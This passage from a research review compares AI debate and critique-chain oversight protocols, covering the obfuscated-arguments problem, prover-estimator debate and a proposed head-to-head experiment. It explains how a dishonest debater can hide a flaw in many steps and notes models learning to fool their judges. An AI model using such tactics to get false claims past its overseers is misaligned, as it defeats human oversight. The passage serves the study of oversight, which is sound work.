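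The researchers also gave the solver extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. This resembles the equal-effort baseline that Wen and colleagues used. Debate still did better than extra thinking on coding and puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia found that selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference compared with using the models' first outputs. Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics gave results no better than the baseline without a critic. Arcadia chose among a few candidates, which applies far less optimization pressure than a full training run, so an untrained critic may be good enough only until the solver learns to get past it.

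These results suggest that a second critique is most useful to a judge who cannot check the first one. But they cover only rebuttals by an interested party. The weakened judge gave better verdicts after reading rebuttals full of capital letters and accusations, and a second critique from a neutral author might have helped it more.

### False arguments with no findable flaw

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to point to the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what is now known as the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps, at least one of them false, such that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong can't tell which step is wrong. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in experiments.

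For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The ranges only need to reach the number's square root, since one of any two factors must be no larger than that, so exactly one of her claims is false. If the judge can't follow Bob's test, Bob has to name the false claim. To find it, he would have to factor the number, which no publicly known method can do. If he guesses, he will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so her argument takes almost no computation.

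A critique chain is open to the same trick. A critic who suspects an error but can't locate it can only write a C1 saying that something is wrong. The C2 critic then checks whether the C1 identifies a real mistake and correctly finds that it doesn't. Requiring critics to name the exact error normally exposes invented complaints, but here it would lead to a correct suspicion being dismissed.

The chain has a partial defence, because its critics read two outputs. If the second output states that the number is not prime, the critics at least know that one of the two is wrong. They still need a reason to believe the second output, and it may contain the same error if the same model wrote both.

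The earlier doubly-efficient protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem because debaters write out the whole argument. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every part works, which would lose much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

### Betting against an estimate

*Prover-estimator debate*, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still narrows the dispute to smaller claims but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is instead of choosing which to attack. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

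In the prime-number example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she cannot find a claim for which 99% is a bad estimate. Sometimes she will pick a true claim and show that Bob was slightly too doubtful, but on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates imply that one of the 100 claims is expected to be false, and a single false claim is enough to defeat her conclusion, so Bob wins if neither player can find the flaw.

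A drawback is that some true arguments also lose. If the number really is prime, all 100 of Alice's claims are true, but Bob can still give each a probability of 99%, and she can show only that each estimate is off by one percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument with many links is unstable if every link is essential. An argument from many overlapping tests of a program can be stable, because some doubt about each test need not cast much doubt on the conclusion.

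The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. An honest estimator can still win on average against a false argument, with computational effort comparable to the prover's. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes the system less useful but doesn't let a false claim through. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the definition to limit the effect of changes in each claim's own probability, rather than in its probability given the others.

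These results are about ideal players, and the first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to expose its mistakes. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

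Guan and Hou argue that ordinary training may not be able to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, but they don't regard the result as a refutation. The models were very small by current standards, the debates were short, and no test contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows that the roles are hard for small models to learn, but it leaves open whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

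A critique chain could use the same idea. A C1 would estimate the probability that each step of the output is correct, and a C2 would look for the least accurate estimate. A critic that suspected a hidden mistake could then say so without making up a location for it.

### The experiment that is missing

A search found no experiment that ran a critique chain and a debate on the same questions. The closest are experiments that compare a critique with and without a rebuttal, and one by Jiang and colleagues that compares experts who may concede with experts who may not.

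A direct test could randomly assign judges from one pool to critique chains or debate, with the same model writing everything except the verdicts. A debate with two opening statements, two replies and a verdict takes five pieces of work, the same as a C2, so the test can match their labour. Comparing both protocols with a vote among five outputs, and with a judge who reads four outputs without any critique, would show whether either adds something beyond extra labour.

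The choice of questions could easily decide the result of a comparison between the two methods. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, one of the two sides was always right, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. The chain of Wen and colleagues had no such guarantee, and guessing on their four-option questions would score 25%. A fair test would have the model generate the debaters' answers and keep the questions on which both first answers were wrong.

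The test could use work in which experts have marked the flaws, such as the material Recchia and colleagues collected, to check whether judges found the actual flaw. Some of the writers should try to get a wrong answer accepted, including with obfuscated arguments, because honest mistakes are a weak test of either protocol.

The test would need many more than the 64 questions per task used in the chain experiments. If judges are right about 65% of the time, detecting a 5-point difference between the protocols with the usual statistical reliability takes about 1,400 independent verdicts for each. Using the same questions in both would reduce that number somewhat. Even a clear result would apply only to judging finished texts. Kenton and colleagues saw the main benefit of a critic only after many steps of training, when the model without one had learned to fool its judge.
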